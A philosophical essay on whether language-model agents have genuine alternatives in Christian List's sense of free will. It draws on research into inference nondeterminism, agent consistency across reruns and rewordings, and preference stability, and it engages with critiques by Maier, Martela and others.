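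To measure the effect, the lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds before the change.

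LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second team built on this work to add deterministic processing to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Output can vary for reasons other than batch size. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers ran each request alone, so that other users' requests could not affect it, and studied the effect of reusing stored calculations for the beginning of a text. This reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which can change the output. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made such differences more common.

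These effects are usually small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of texts requested from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds differed at only a few token positions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the changes to near-ties between the two highest scores and tests whether further training can make the model's choice in these cases more stable.

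This is consistent with token-level determinism, because the other requests in the batch and the contents of the server's store are part of the full computational state. Given the same requests in the same batches, the server does the same thing every time. The Feynman experiment also shows that different texts can be the same action. Queens is part of New York City, so the two most common answers state the same fact about Feynman's birthplace and are not evidence that the model's beliefs differed.

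### Where the same beliefs and goals leave room

List's test requires two histories in which the agent has the same beliefs and goals up to now but then acts differently. A language model has much less hidden detail that could vary than the diner's brain does. From one token to the next, it carries forward only the transcript, meaning the context plus everything it has written so far. Servers store intermediate numbers, but they compute them from the transcript and the weights and keep them only to save time.

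So if we fix the weights and the exact transcript, little can vary except the random numbers and the rounding differences that come from batches and stored calculations. Any other alternatives must come from treating different transcripts as the same agential state. (We could also round the weights slightly and say that the beliefs and goals survive, but this raises the same question of which differences matter.)

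A theory of agency could plausibly leave out the seed, since the model never receives it as text and nobody would explain a refund by citing the agent's seed. If agential states don't include the seed, all four actions in the table are agentially possible at T = 1, but only one is possible under greedy choice.

Unlike the ions in the diner's brain, though, the seed realises none of the agent's beliefs. It is more like a coin tossed next to the agent. List's definition doesn't depend on this difference, but the difference makes the objection that the choice is a fluke harder to answer for the model than for the diner. A defender can reply that the draw does not settle the action by itself, because the same draw of 0.7 can lead to different actions if the temperature changes or the context gives the actions different scores.

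A seed also limits the number of alternatives. If the software sets one 64-bit seed at the start and everything the agent receives from outside stays the same, there are at most 2⁶⁴ possible histories, or about 18 billion billion. That is enough for every combination of 64 two-way choices to be possible at the outset, but not every combination of 65.

The timing of the branching also matters. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes that the customer has waited three weeks and deserves a refund, these words become part of the transcript, and a description of the agent's beliefs and goals would include what they express. If another run of the same agent writes that store credit will do, the two runs no longer have the same agential history. By the time either run acts, its stated reasons may leave only one action possible, just as the ten-digit system had no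 alternatives left after Low, Low. In that case, the agent had alternatives only earlier, while it was still working out what to do.

### A hundred ways to make one complaint

Different wording can lead to different actions even when seeds play no part. Imagine a shop whose agent deals with complaints about late deliveries. The policy allows either a refund or store credit. We write 100 versions of a complaint about a jacket that arrived late, all with the same facts in different words. We run the agent under greedy choice, with arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, so each version gets the same answer every time. Everyone who reads the transcripts gives the same description of the agent: it believes that the jacket was late and that the policy allows both remedies, and it wants to satisfy the customer at a reasonable cost. It gives 70 refunds and 30 store credits. (All the numbers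 in this example are invented.)

If that description includes everything relevant, the 100 computational histories share one agential history up to the decision, which can continue in two ways. List's test then implies that the agent could have given a refund to any of the 30 customers who received credit. Rerunning one of those 30 transcripts will never produce a refund, but this doesn't conflict with the test, because a rerun keeps the exact wording fixed and the description leaves the wording out. A different set of versions might give a figure other than 70%.

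But the description may have left something out. Suppose we reread the transcripts and notice that 25 of the customers said in passing that they often shop there.

| Does the customer mention shopping there often? | Refunds | Store credits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 24 |
| No | 69 | 6 |

Regular customers can easily spend credit, so it makes sense to give it to them. We should therefore have included the agent's belief that the customer will be back in these 25 cases. The rule "credit for regulars, refunds for everyone else" predicts 93 of the 100 decisions, while always predicting a refund would be right 70 times. Most of the apparent openness came from a variable we had missed, like the diners' memories of a bad salad. Seven decisions still don't fit the rule.

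We could also account for these seven by dividing the transcripts until each group contained only one, but that would give us a list of transcripts, not a description of anyone's beliefs and goals. We need a way to tell which differences belong in the description. With a language model, we can change one phrase, run the agent again and see whether the action changes, which nobody could do with a diner.

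Suppose that adding "I shop here often" to a customer's message makes the agent give store credit instead of a refund. If this is because the agent now believes that the customer will come back, "this is my fifth order this year" should have the same effect, and "I'm moving abroad next week" should reverse it. If other phrases with the same meaning leave the refund in place, a belief about the customer does not explain the change. We therefore have good reason to include a difference in the agential state if its effect survives rewording. The effect of starting with "Hi" instead of "Hello" probably wouldn't, though we would have to check whether other signs of friendliness had the same effect.

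An agent whose decisions depend on such details would have alternatives in List's sense, but engineers would treat this as a fault because they want the agent to give the same answer to the same complaint, however the customer words it. Kokko's worry that indeterminism only makes people act against their reasons applies here too, except where the reasons for a refund and for credit are about equally strong.

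### Repeating an identical request

If researchers give a model exactly the same text several times, they don't need to decide which transcripts to group together. Only the random draws and server conditions can differ.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, did this with requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits. One of them paraphrased nine public policies and wrote 310 requests that were meant to be close calls. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times at a temperature of 1. It approved 65 requests in some tries but denied the same requests in others. Since the policy and the request were the same each time, this is direct evidence of branching, provided that the random draws are not part of the agential state.

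The other 245 requests got the same decision in all four tries, but four tries are too few to rule out a different decision. A model with a 10% chance of approving a request will deny it four times in a row about 66% of the time. If we can inspect a model's probabilities, it would be better to look up the probability of each decision directly.

Yao and colleagues also show how additional information can rule out an alternative. One customer asked for a refund on a computer game after an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. He had bought it nine days earlier and played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in one of six tries when it was given no past cases. It approved none of six when the researchers added three similar past cases marked as denied, and all six when they changed only the recorded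 decisions to approvals. Because past decisions are part of the agent's visible circumstances, the difference between none and six is not branching. Across the 65 requests, switching the recorded decisions to approvals raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points.

The facts in the past cases had a less obvious effect. When Yao and colleagues hid the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests about 26 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. They suggest that the request may look weaker beside stronger cases. Something that seems irrelevant may therefore affect a decision through how the agent compares cases, which is a reason to be careful about calling any difference in the context meaningless.

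Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks that required several tools in a row, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and arranging a meeting. All 1,140 runs used a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details that the agents entered into them.

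Some of those details were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, and nobody would call them different actions. The differences in the sequence of tools matter more, and they were larger for vague requests. The sequences averaged 0.79 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.89 for more definite tasks. We would expect this if a vague request gives the agent a goal that several plans would serve. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, which fits the suggestion that alternatives are mostly open early on.

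An earlier study, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required them to combine information from several sources. Ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. When the runs followed at most two different sequences, 82–87% of the answers were right, compared with 41–65% when they followed at least four. On the questions where the agents varied more and made more mistakes, several searches may have been open to an agent because nothing it believed showed which one would work.

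Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models attempted general research tasks and handled refunds and bookings at a simulated customer-service desk, with five runs per task. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so the remaining differences between those models' runs came from things like rounding and batch size. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. All 15 models were only modestly consistent, and the newest were not reliably better.

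This shows that even without sampling, small numerical differences can grow until they change whether an agent succeeds. But the measure records only success or failure, so an agent that fails in five different ways counts as perfectly consistent, as does one that succeeds by two different methods. The study also does not separate variation caused by sampling from variation caused by numerical differences, because models that do not let users set the temperature ran at their default settings.

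A good test for branching would compare what the agents did and ignore differences in phrasing. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. They start two runs of one agent from the same state, use a model of logical inference to detect where the runs contradict each other, and add up the disagreement expected over the rest of the runs. This measure should count "Queens" and "New York City" as agreement, and a refund and a denial as disagreement.

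### Changing the words

The closest real counterpart to the 100 complaints is Colin Priest's *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026). Priest took American consumers' complaints about financial companies and had two language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, which combined different ages, education levels, incomes and places of residence. He told the models to preserve every fact. His main test used 1,000 new complaints, which produced 72,000 versions. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

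Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Changes to the facts, such as adding a documented error by the bank, had 49 to 387 times as large an effect as changes of style. The systems therefore responded strongly to reasons, but wording still affected some decisions.

We cannot infer from the disagreement rate how many complaints could have received either decision. If one of the 36 versions of a complaint receives money, 35 of the 630 possible pairs of versions disagree, or 5.6%. If 18 versions receive money and 18 do not, 51% of the pairs disagree. So an average of 5.6% could mean that every complaint has one version whose decision differs from the other 35, or that about 11% of complaints are evenly split and the rest always get the same decision.

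Priest also looked for what distinguishes the versions, as we did with the regular customers. If the systems favour educated or wealthy writers, the description of their attitudes should include that prejudice. He found that older, college-educated and wealthier styles did get slightly more generous remedies, but the groups differed by at most half a percentage point. For the one system that reports a probability for each remedy, style effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options, and noise.

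This favours the view that irrelevant wording causes most of the variation, although prejudice about the writer's background is only one of many things a better description might include. The rewrites may also have changed some facts. Two other language models checked a sample and reported changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of cases respectively. But decisions also varied among rewrites that neither model flagged. When Priest converted all the complaints to a single standard style, one system's gap between education levels fell by 94%, but its decisions on individual complaints became no more stable.

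In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested ten models on about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Some variants used paraphrases or synonyms, and others changed only the presentation, for example by reordering or reformatting the question. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer more often, by about 20 percentage points, even though the researchers had matched the severity of the changes. We might expect similar effects if the models were reacting only to superficial features, so the gap suggests that some paraphrases shift the meaning slightly. In that case, a finer description of the agent's beliefs would differ between the two wordings. The gap could also mean that models are more sensitive to particular words than to layout, whatever the words mean. The agents usually took the same first action after a paraphrase, but their reasoning began to differ from the second step.

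Other experiments vary wording that clearly does belong in an intentional description. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked models for advice on high-stakes decisions, stating the same probabilities either as chances of gain or as chances of loss. In conversational prompts, repeated answers to one framing disagreed 7% of the time, which reflects sampling alone, while answers to the two framings disagreed 34% of the time. Psychologists have long explained human choices by whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss, so the framing would be part of the agential state, and the 7% is therefore better evidence of branching than the 34%.

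*DRIP-R* (2026) tested how four models decide refund requests under ambiguous shop policies. It told some agents to be direct and others to be very helpful, and the very helpful agents denied significantly fewer requests in all four models. But the different instructions plausibly gave the agents different goals, so the result does not show that either kind of agent could have decided differently with the same beliefs and goals.

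A small experiment in *Read and Ignore* (2026) is harder to classify. Researchers gave agents open-ended prompts, then reworded the prompts without intending to change their meaning. In a scenario about education, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction. It did so in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording, and in all with another. Outcomes hardly varied between runs of the same rewording, but pooling the two rewordings produces a mixture, as in the refund example. The percentages alone can't show whether the two rewordings gave the agent the same goal and irrelevant words determined the outcome, or whether one of them implied, to the model if not to the researchers, that it should wait to be told what to do. The model's broader habits of rereading material and writing no files stayed the same throughout.

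### Do the goals stay the same?

We can treat 100 transcripts as one agential state only if the agent has the same goals in all of them. If changing the wording also changes what the model prefers, its different actions come from different goals and are not evidence of branching.

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes and working out a ranking that fits the answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied this method to seven models and four topics, such as countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to build them, and no model scored below 88% on any topic. This suggests that a model has fairly stable preferences when it answers questions of this form. But the paper also found that outcomes a model prefers do not necessarily work as incentives when it carries out a task.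 A ranking from a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to the goals of an agent deciding about refunds.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports similar regularity in economic choices. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, it almost always preferred A to C, with scores from 0.957 to 1 depending on the model. But adding an option changed how the model chose between the existing ones. The diner behaves similarly when bread appears on the menu, so this need not show that a model's goals are unstable, but it does mean that a description of the agent has to include all its options.

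The remaining inconsistencies could be random noise around one fixed ranking. Branching would require this, because the goals must stay the same while the choices vary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this explanation. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has a single ranking with independent noise, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The researchers found significant violations of this rule in every model and every set of questions. No single ranking could account for these violations, and several rankings predicted the choices better than one.

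Deployment context seems to affect models' preferences more than phrasing does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' choices between countries across different deployment contexts and phrasings. Changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing had a significant effect in 10%. An agent's role would normally be part of its agential state, so we can control for the effect of context by giving all 100 versions of the complaint to the same shop's agent. We can't control for phrasing in the same way, because the versions differ in their phrasing.

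Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found highly stable rankings across identical runs, but it used greedy decoding, which would produce nearly the same output each time even if rewording the prompt would change the preferences. The researchers therefore also asked about every pair of values in five different phrasings and combined the answers.

If a model does have several rankings, the 30 store credits may have come from a different goal. Some phrases may lead the model to rank keeping the shop's money above pleasing the customer, and others may do the reverse. The 30 agents would then have had a different goal from the 70, and a refund would not have been open to them in List's sense. To check this, we could continue the conversation with one agent from each group, ask new questions about money and customers, and see whether the agent that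 chose store credit again favors the shop's money. If the two agents disagreed only about the jacket, we would have a better reason to say that they had the same goals and took different actions.

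## Do language-model agents have alternatives to choose from?

Whether the refund agent could have acted differently, in List's sense, depends partly on whether it has beliefs and goals at all. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, which he posted in late 2024 and revised twice in 2025, List sets three conditions for free will that he thinks a machine could meet:

- It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
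- It sometimes has several courses of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

He leaves consciousness out of the definition. He argues for the second condition by applying the top-down argument to machines. If treating a system as an intentional agent explains its behaviour well, we have good reason to think it is one and therefore has the options we attribute to agents in such explanations.

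List argues that a system running on deterministic algorithms can still have alternatives, because what is possible for it depends on the level at which we describe it. A computer's micro-state, which covers huge numbers of binary operations, may allow only one next step, while its macro-state, which covers its beliefs and goals, allows more than one. In this sense, the agent that gave a customer store credit for the late jacket could have given a refund.

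This reply shows that determinism in the algorithm does not rule out alternatives for the agent, but not that any particular agent has them. Suppose the shop improves its agent until it gives credit to every customer it expects to return and a refund to everyone else, whatever the wording or the seed. Beliefs and goals now explain its decisions perfectly, so by List's top-down argument it is a paradigm case of an agent with options. But when it believes a customer will return, it always gives credit, so by List's formal definition it has no alternative.

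The example of the diner's bread showed the same gap. In her case, List could reply that people occasionally order things they like less. Engineers try to remove such lapses from their agents, so the reply weakens as the agents improve.

List always chooses a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, as his friends can predict, but he says that he still has the capacity to choose otherwise. His formal definition allows for that if there is a small chance that he will order wine, but the improved refund agent has no chance of giving a regular customer a refund. List has to say either that the agent lacks alternatives or that an action is an option if it appears as one in a good explanation. The second answer would bring him close to Maier, who takes options as basic, but the branching histories would then add little to his account.

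The temperature setting raises the same difficulty. Sampling leaves several actions open and greedy choice leaves only one, so an operator could create or remove alternatives by changing one number. Yet the best explanation of the agent's usual action would still be that it looks up the order because it wants to check the customer's story.

List finds further support in the way people ask for explanations. We ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction rather than stopping, and an intentional explanation has the right form to answer this because it mentions both options. This is weak evidence for alternatives, because we also ask why a bridge collapsed rather than staying up, without thinking the bridge had options.

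### When the agent description explains more

Almost anything can be described as an agent. We can say that a thermostat "believes" that the room is too cold, "wants" it to be 20 degrees and "chooses" to turn on the heating. To avoid attributing free will to thermostats, List requires the agent description to be "explanatorily superior" to one without agency. The thermostat's agent description fails this requirement because "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" explains everything the thermostat does.

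His other negative case is a chess computer that considers every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. List says we could equally describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to the next. He thinks this description, which mentions no choice, explains the play just as well.

I doubt that it does. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions, so nobody could write the rule out as a list. Stated briefly, the rule is "play the move with the highest score", which brings back the options and the comparison between them. List half concedes this in a footnote, saying one might argue that a rule that depends on the scores has not really eliminated choice. He also says that an AI system could merit being described as an agent if it were so complex that other explanations became practically infeasible. A strong chess program seems to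 meet that standard already.

Complexity can't be enough on its own, though. Nobody can predict a storm by following its molecules, but forecasters use air pressure and wind speed, and they never need to ask what the storm wants. The agent description has to do better than every rival, including rivals at a fairly high level. For the refund agent, the candidates might look like this:

| Description | Decisions it predicts, out of 100 | What it takes to apply it to a new complaint |
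|---|---|---|
| "It usually gives refunds" | 70 | Nothing |
| "It gives credit to customers it expects to return, and refunds to the rest" | 93 | Reading the complaint |
| The complete computation | 100 | Billions of arithmetical operations for every token |

The complete computation is more accurate, but it explains little because it doesn't identify what the 24 regular customers who received credit have in common. A more serious rival would be a rule about words, such as "it gives credit when the message contains 'often'", which might predict the same 93 decisions. Rewording the messages would distinguish this rule from the explanation that the agent gives credit to regular customers, since only the rule about words predicts credit for "the zip often sticks".

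### Minecraft, drones and AlphaZero

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, has applied List's three conditions to two agents that use language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone that Martela invented, with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* (2025), he concluded that both agents meet all three conditions. He says that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand them and predict what they will do, and that this applies broadly to current language-model agents.

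Martela means "functional" free will. According to Ethical Psychology (2025), a blog that summarises his article, an agent has this if it acts on intentions, recognises genuine alternatives and controls its actions accordingly. He contrasts it with "physical" free will, the ability to alter physical chains of causes, which he does not claim the two agents have. He can therefore accept that a model's computational state fixes each of its tokens.

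Voyager is the stronger case because it exists and people can watch it play. Suppose a Minecraft agent has three iron ingots, enough for a pickaxe or a bucket but not both, and it makes the pickaxe. "It wanted to mine diamonds" is a good explanation, and it makes most sense if the agent could have made the bucket instead. But we cannot tell from one game whether an agent with the same beliefs and the same wish for diamonds would ever have made the bucket. To find out, we would have to run it many times from that point. Spitenik has no record of behaviour to explain, so it can illustrate how the conditions apply but cannot be evidence that any real drone meets them.

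Maier's *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023) sets a stricter standard. An agent has free will in his sense if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them. A description in terms of options must be true of the system, not just useful. Maier gives marionettes and drones as examples of non-agents that we can usefully describe this way. He presumably means remote-controlled drones. Martela's drone, by contrast, is supposed to select its own actions, as is the one that List imagines guarding a coastline and responding to threats that nobody defined in advance.

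Maier starts with animals. A dolphin can take several routes to the same place, and Steward argues that the dolphin settles which one it takes, whereas outside forces settle the path of a rock rolling down a hill. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, also appears to choose among several possible moves. Maier thinks we should trust this appearance unless we find a reason not to, and he examines several possible reasons.

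One objection is that programmed systems have no options. Maier accepts this for a pocket calculator, which can only answer "4 + 4" with 8, and perhaps for minor video game characters that only seem to have options. But AlphaZero relies on neural networks that extracted patterns from data, and its programmers wrote no rule for which move to play. If "programmed" covers this too, it also covers human brains, which process information in ways that we cannot inspect from inside. Maier also rejects the idea that an agent must be made of living matter. He is unpersuaded that it needs a body, partly because its free actions might be verbal, such as giving one answer rather than another.

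His inductive argument is weaker for language models than for dolphins or AlphaZero. A language model learns from text in which people describe weighing their options, so it will produce similar descriptions whether or not any weighing affects what it does. A dolphin's hesitation between two channels isn't learned from such text. Apparent deliberation in a transcript is therefore weak evidence until we check it against the agent's actions.

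Maier also says that most sophisticated AI systems are not deterministic in the computer scientist's sense, because they can give different outputs for the same input. This is true only if "input" leaves out the seed and anything else that fixes the next token, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. He thinks physical determinism would threaten people and machines equally, and that both need a form of compatibilism that does not rely on special features of human psychology, such as desires about one's own desires.

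### Lasting beliefs and goals

All three philosophers' arguments require language-model agents to have something like beliefs and goals. List considers the objection that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces statistically fitting text and gives inconsistent answers to different people. He replies by drawing on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text. Training rewards a model only for good predictions, but the model might come to represent the world as a by-product, much as evolution selected only for reproduction but produced animals with beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it a largely empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

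List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of where places are and when events happened. These representations held up when the researchers changed the prompt, and some individual neurons encoded coordinates in space or time. This is a good answer to the claim that models contain only statistics about words, but it doesn't show that models have goals, since a model could represent the world accurately without wanting anything. The evidence that models' preferences stay the same across contexts is more mixed.

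List also notes that we have a reason to build systems with stable beliefs and goals, since their behaviour would be easier to explain. But that is no reason to think that existing agents have such beliefs and goals.

Inconsistency between conversations matters less than it may seem. List attributes free will to the whole choice-making system, not to the computer that runs it. The refund agent consists of a model, its instructions, its transcript and its tools, and it might keep the same beliefs throughout one complaint even if the bare model answers other users differently. People also decide differently when a question is reworded, so inconsistency by itself would count against them too. This comparison doesn't answer the claim that a model has no beliefs at all, because we have much better reason to accept that people have beliefs.

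A belief could also exist and have no effect. List's third condition addresses this with two tests, which he and Peter Menzies developed for mental causes in general. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would still act that way with it in similar circumstances. In the refund example, the belief that a customer will return passes both tests in most cases, but not all.

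The third condition seems to conflict with the second. A belief has most control over an action when it always leads to that action, but alternatives exist only if the agent's beliefs and goals sometimes lead to other actions. List can reply that the state in control is the *intention*, which the agent forms when it decides. Several actions are open to the agent before it decides, and the intention then determines which one it performs.

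If an agent writes out its reasoning, we can look for the point where it makes a decision. For example, the line "I will offer store credit" might appear in the transcript shortly before the agent issues the credit. Suppose we change the line to "I will offer a refund" and let the agent continue. If it now pays the refund, the written intention controls the action. If it still issues credit, the line was only commentary, and we have to look for the decision elsewhere. Neither result would show whether the agent could have formed a different intention, which depends on the earlier part of the transcript.

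### Running the agent again

Neither List nor Maier discusses what may seem the most obvious objection to alternatives in a program, which is that we can rerun it from the same state. If we restore the exact state the refund agent was in before it decided about the jacket, it will give credit every time, just as the chess program repeats its move. We can watch the agent's only possible future repeat, whereas for the diner determinism is a hypothesis, and nobody has seen her order the soup twice from the same state. Someone could therefore accept List's argument for people and reject it for programs.

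The rerun comes close to testing for the capacity to act otherwise with all the physical facts fixed, which incompatibilists typically require, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But List has accepted from the start that an agent in a deterministic world would fail such a test. Seeing the program fail makes us more confident that it is deterministic and adds no new premise to the argument. If physics is deterministic, an exact copy of the diner in an exact copy of the restaurant would also order the soup every time. The difference between her and the program would then be that we can rerun the program but can't copy her and her surroundings exactly.

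People and language-model agents may still differ in principle. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, so an exact rerun of a person might be impossible even for a civilisation with unlimited resources. That would stop us from observing the diner's single future, but it would not give her a second one. If physics is indeterministic in a way that affects brains, copies of her might order different meals. But then the relevant difference would be indeterminism, which an engineer could also give the agent by replacing its pseudo-random numbers with measurements of a quantum process.

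A subtler difference is that a rerun produces the same tokens even though it does not restore the chip's temperature or the exact voltages in its circuits. So the program's future is fixed at a level well above the physics. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a level, at which a person's next choice would be settled however her ions were arranged. A defender of the agent's alternatives therefore cannot simply apply the account about ions to machines, and has to rely on the seed or the wording instead.

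Reruns can also show alternatives. If an agent samples its tokens and we restore the same transcript many times with a new seed each time, we should see it take different actions, and we can count how often it takes each. A psychologist could estimate such frequencies only from different people. These frequencies won't persuade an incompatibilist that the agent could have done otherwise, just as identical runs don't persuade List that it couldn't have, because the two disagree about whether the seed should stay fixed.

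An operator could also run a copy of the agent and read its decision before letting the original answer the customer. The operator would then know the original's answer with near certainty. When List says that free agents can be predictable, he is thinking of people whose reasons a predictor can understand, whereas running a copy works even when the decision depends on a quirk of wording. But the operator still learns only what the agent *will* do, which is also what the scanner in the cellar revealed about the diner. Nor could the agent use the preview instead of deciding. If the operator adds "you are going to give credit" to the transcript, the agent is no longer in the state the copy was in, and it may do something else.

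### If we could read the model's internals

List relies on the fact that the low-level workings of AI systems are hard to understand. Researchers are developing tools to interpret these workings, and might one day be able to explain every decision of the refund agent without mentioning beliefs or options. How much this would matter depends on which version of List's test we use. In his December 2024 abstract, the test is whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent with alternatives. In the final version of August 2025, it is only whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to do so. A complete account of the mechanism could make the agent description dispensable and still leave us with good reasons to use it, just as we can explain all of a watch's gears and still say that the watch is for telling the time.

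The tools' findings would matter more than their completeness. Suppose researchers find a quantity inside the model that rises whenever the customer seems likely to come back, however the customer puts it, and that raising it artificially makes the agent offer credit. That quantity would function as a belief, and the agent description would be more secure than before. But if the quantity rises whenever the word "often" appears, even in "the zip often sticks", then we had read the belief into the transcripts, and the options that depended on it would also be in doubt.

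This creates a problem for anyone who defines free will by what observers have to assume. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* quotes Martela as saying that something has free will if we must assume it makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour. On that criterion, an agent could lose its alternatives because someone published a better method of analysis, even though the agent had not changed. List avoids this by treating a good explanation as an indicator of agency. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but she doesn't lose the ability if the licence turns out to be a forgery. Similarly, new tools could show that we had been wrong about an agent's alternatives, but could not remove alternatives the agent had.

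In principle, the objection applies equally to people. Payton's imaginary supercomputer, which describes a taxi driver's choices as patterns of firing neurons, is the human counterpart of complete interpretability for a language model. In practice, the objection will apply to models first, because researchers with access to a model can already record every number it computes.

### Goals that come from a developer

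*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's three conditions are necessary for free will but not sufficient. It distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing goals flexibly without a human directing each step |
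| Strong free will | Also being able to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values |
| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on one's reasons |

The critique places current AI systems, including the most advanced language models, at the first level at most. It argues that revising ultimate goals requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing can matter to an agent that feels nothing. It also warns that if we call such systems free, developers will be able to escape blame by saying that the system made the decision.

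Some of these criticisms are mistaken. According to the critique, List conflates the free will that systems might have now with the free will that responsibility requires, but List says explicitly that responsibility takes more than free will, including a capacity for moral thought. The critique also describes him as treating agent-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power, whereas his third condition requires beliefs and desires to be causes. The worry about developers is a reasonable policy concern, particularly since Aalto University reports Martela's view that moral responsibility may move from developers to agents. But developers could be liable for what an agent does even if the agent had a choice, just as a restaurant can be liable for a mistake its waiter chose to make.

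The critique also cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. These findings are evidence about what ordinary speakers mean by "free will". As with the charge that List changes the meaning of "can", evidence about usage does not settle what it takes to have alternatives.

The strongest part of the critique concerns where goals come from. It follows the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, whereas a goal written by a developer does not originate with the system. List replies that this demand would rule out human freedom too, because nobody controls everything that shaped her personality, preferences and beliefs. He is right if the demand is for a starting point that nothing has shaped. A more modest requirement is that an agent be able to revise its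 goals, and here people and current agents may well differ. A person brought up to value money can come to think she was wrong and give most of hers away. The refund agent may reason at length about how to satisfy customers, but the shop decides whether satisfying them remains its goal.

That difference could matter a great deal for responsibility, and the critique may be right to reserve the phrase "strong free will" for agents that can revise their goals. It matters less for whether an agent has alternatives. Someone who has never questioned the goals she grew up with can still choose between soup and salad, and a goal that the shop has fixed does not by itself prevent an agent from choosing between a refund and store credit.
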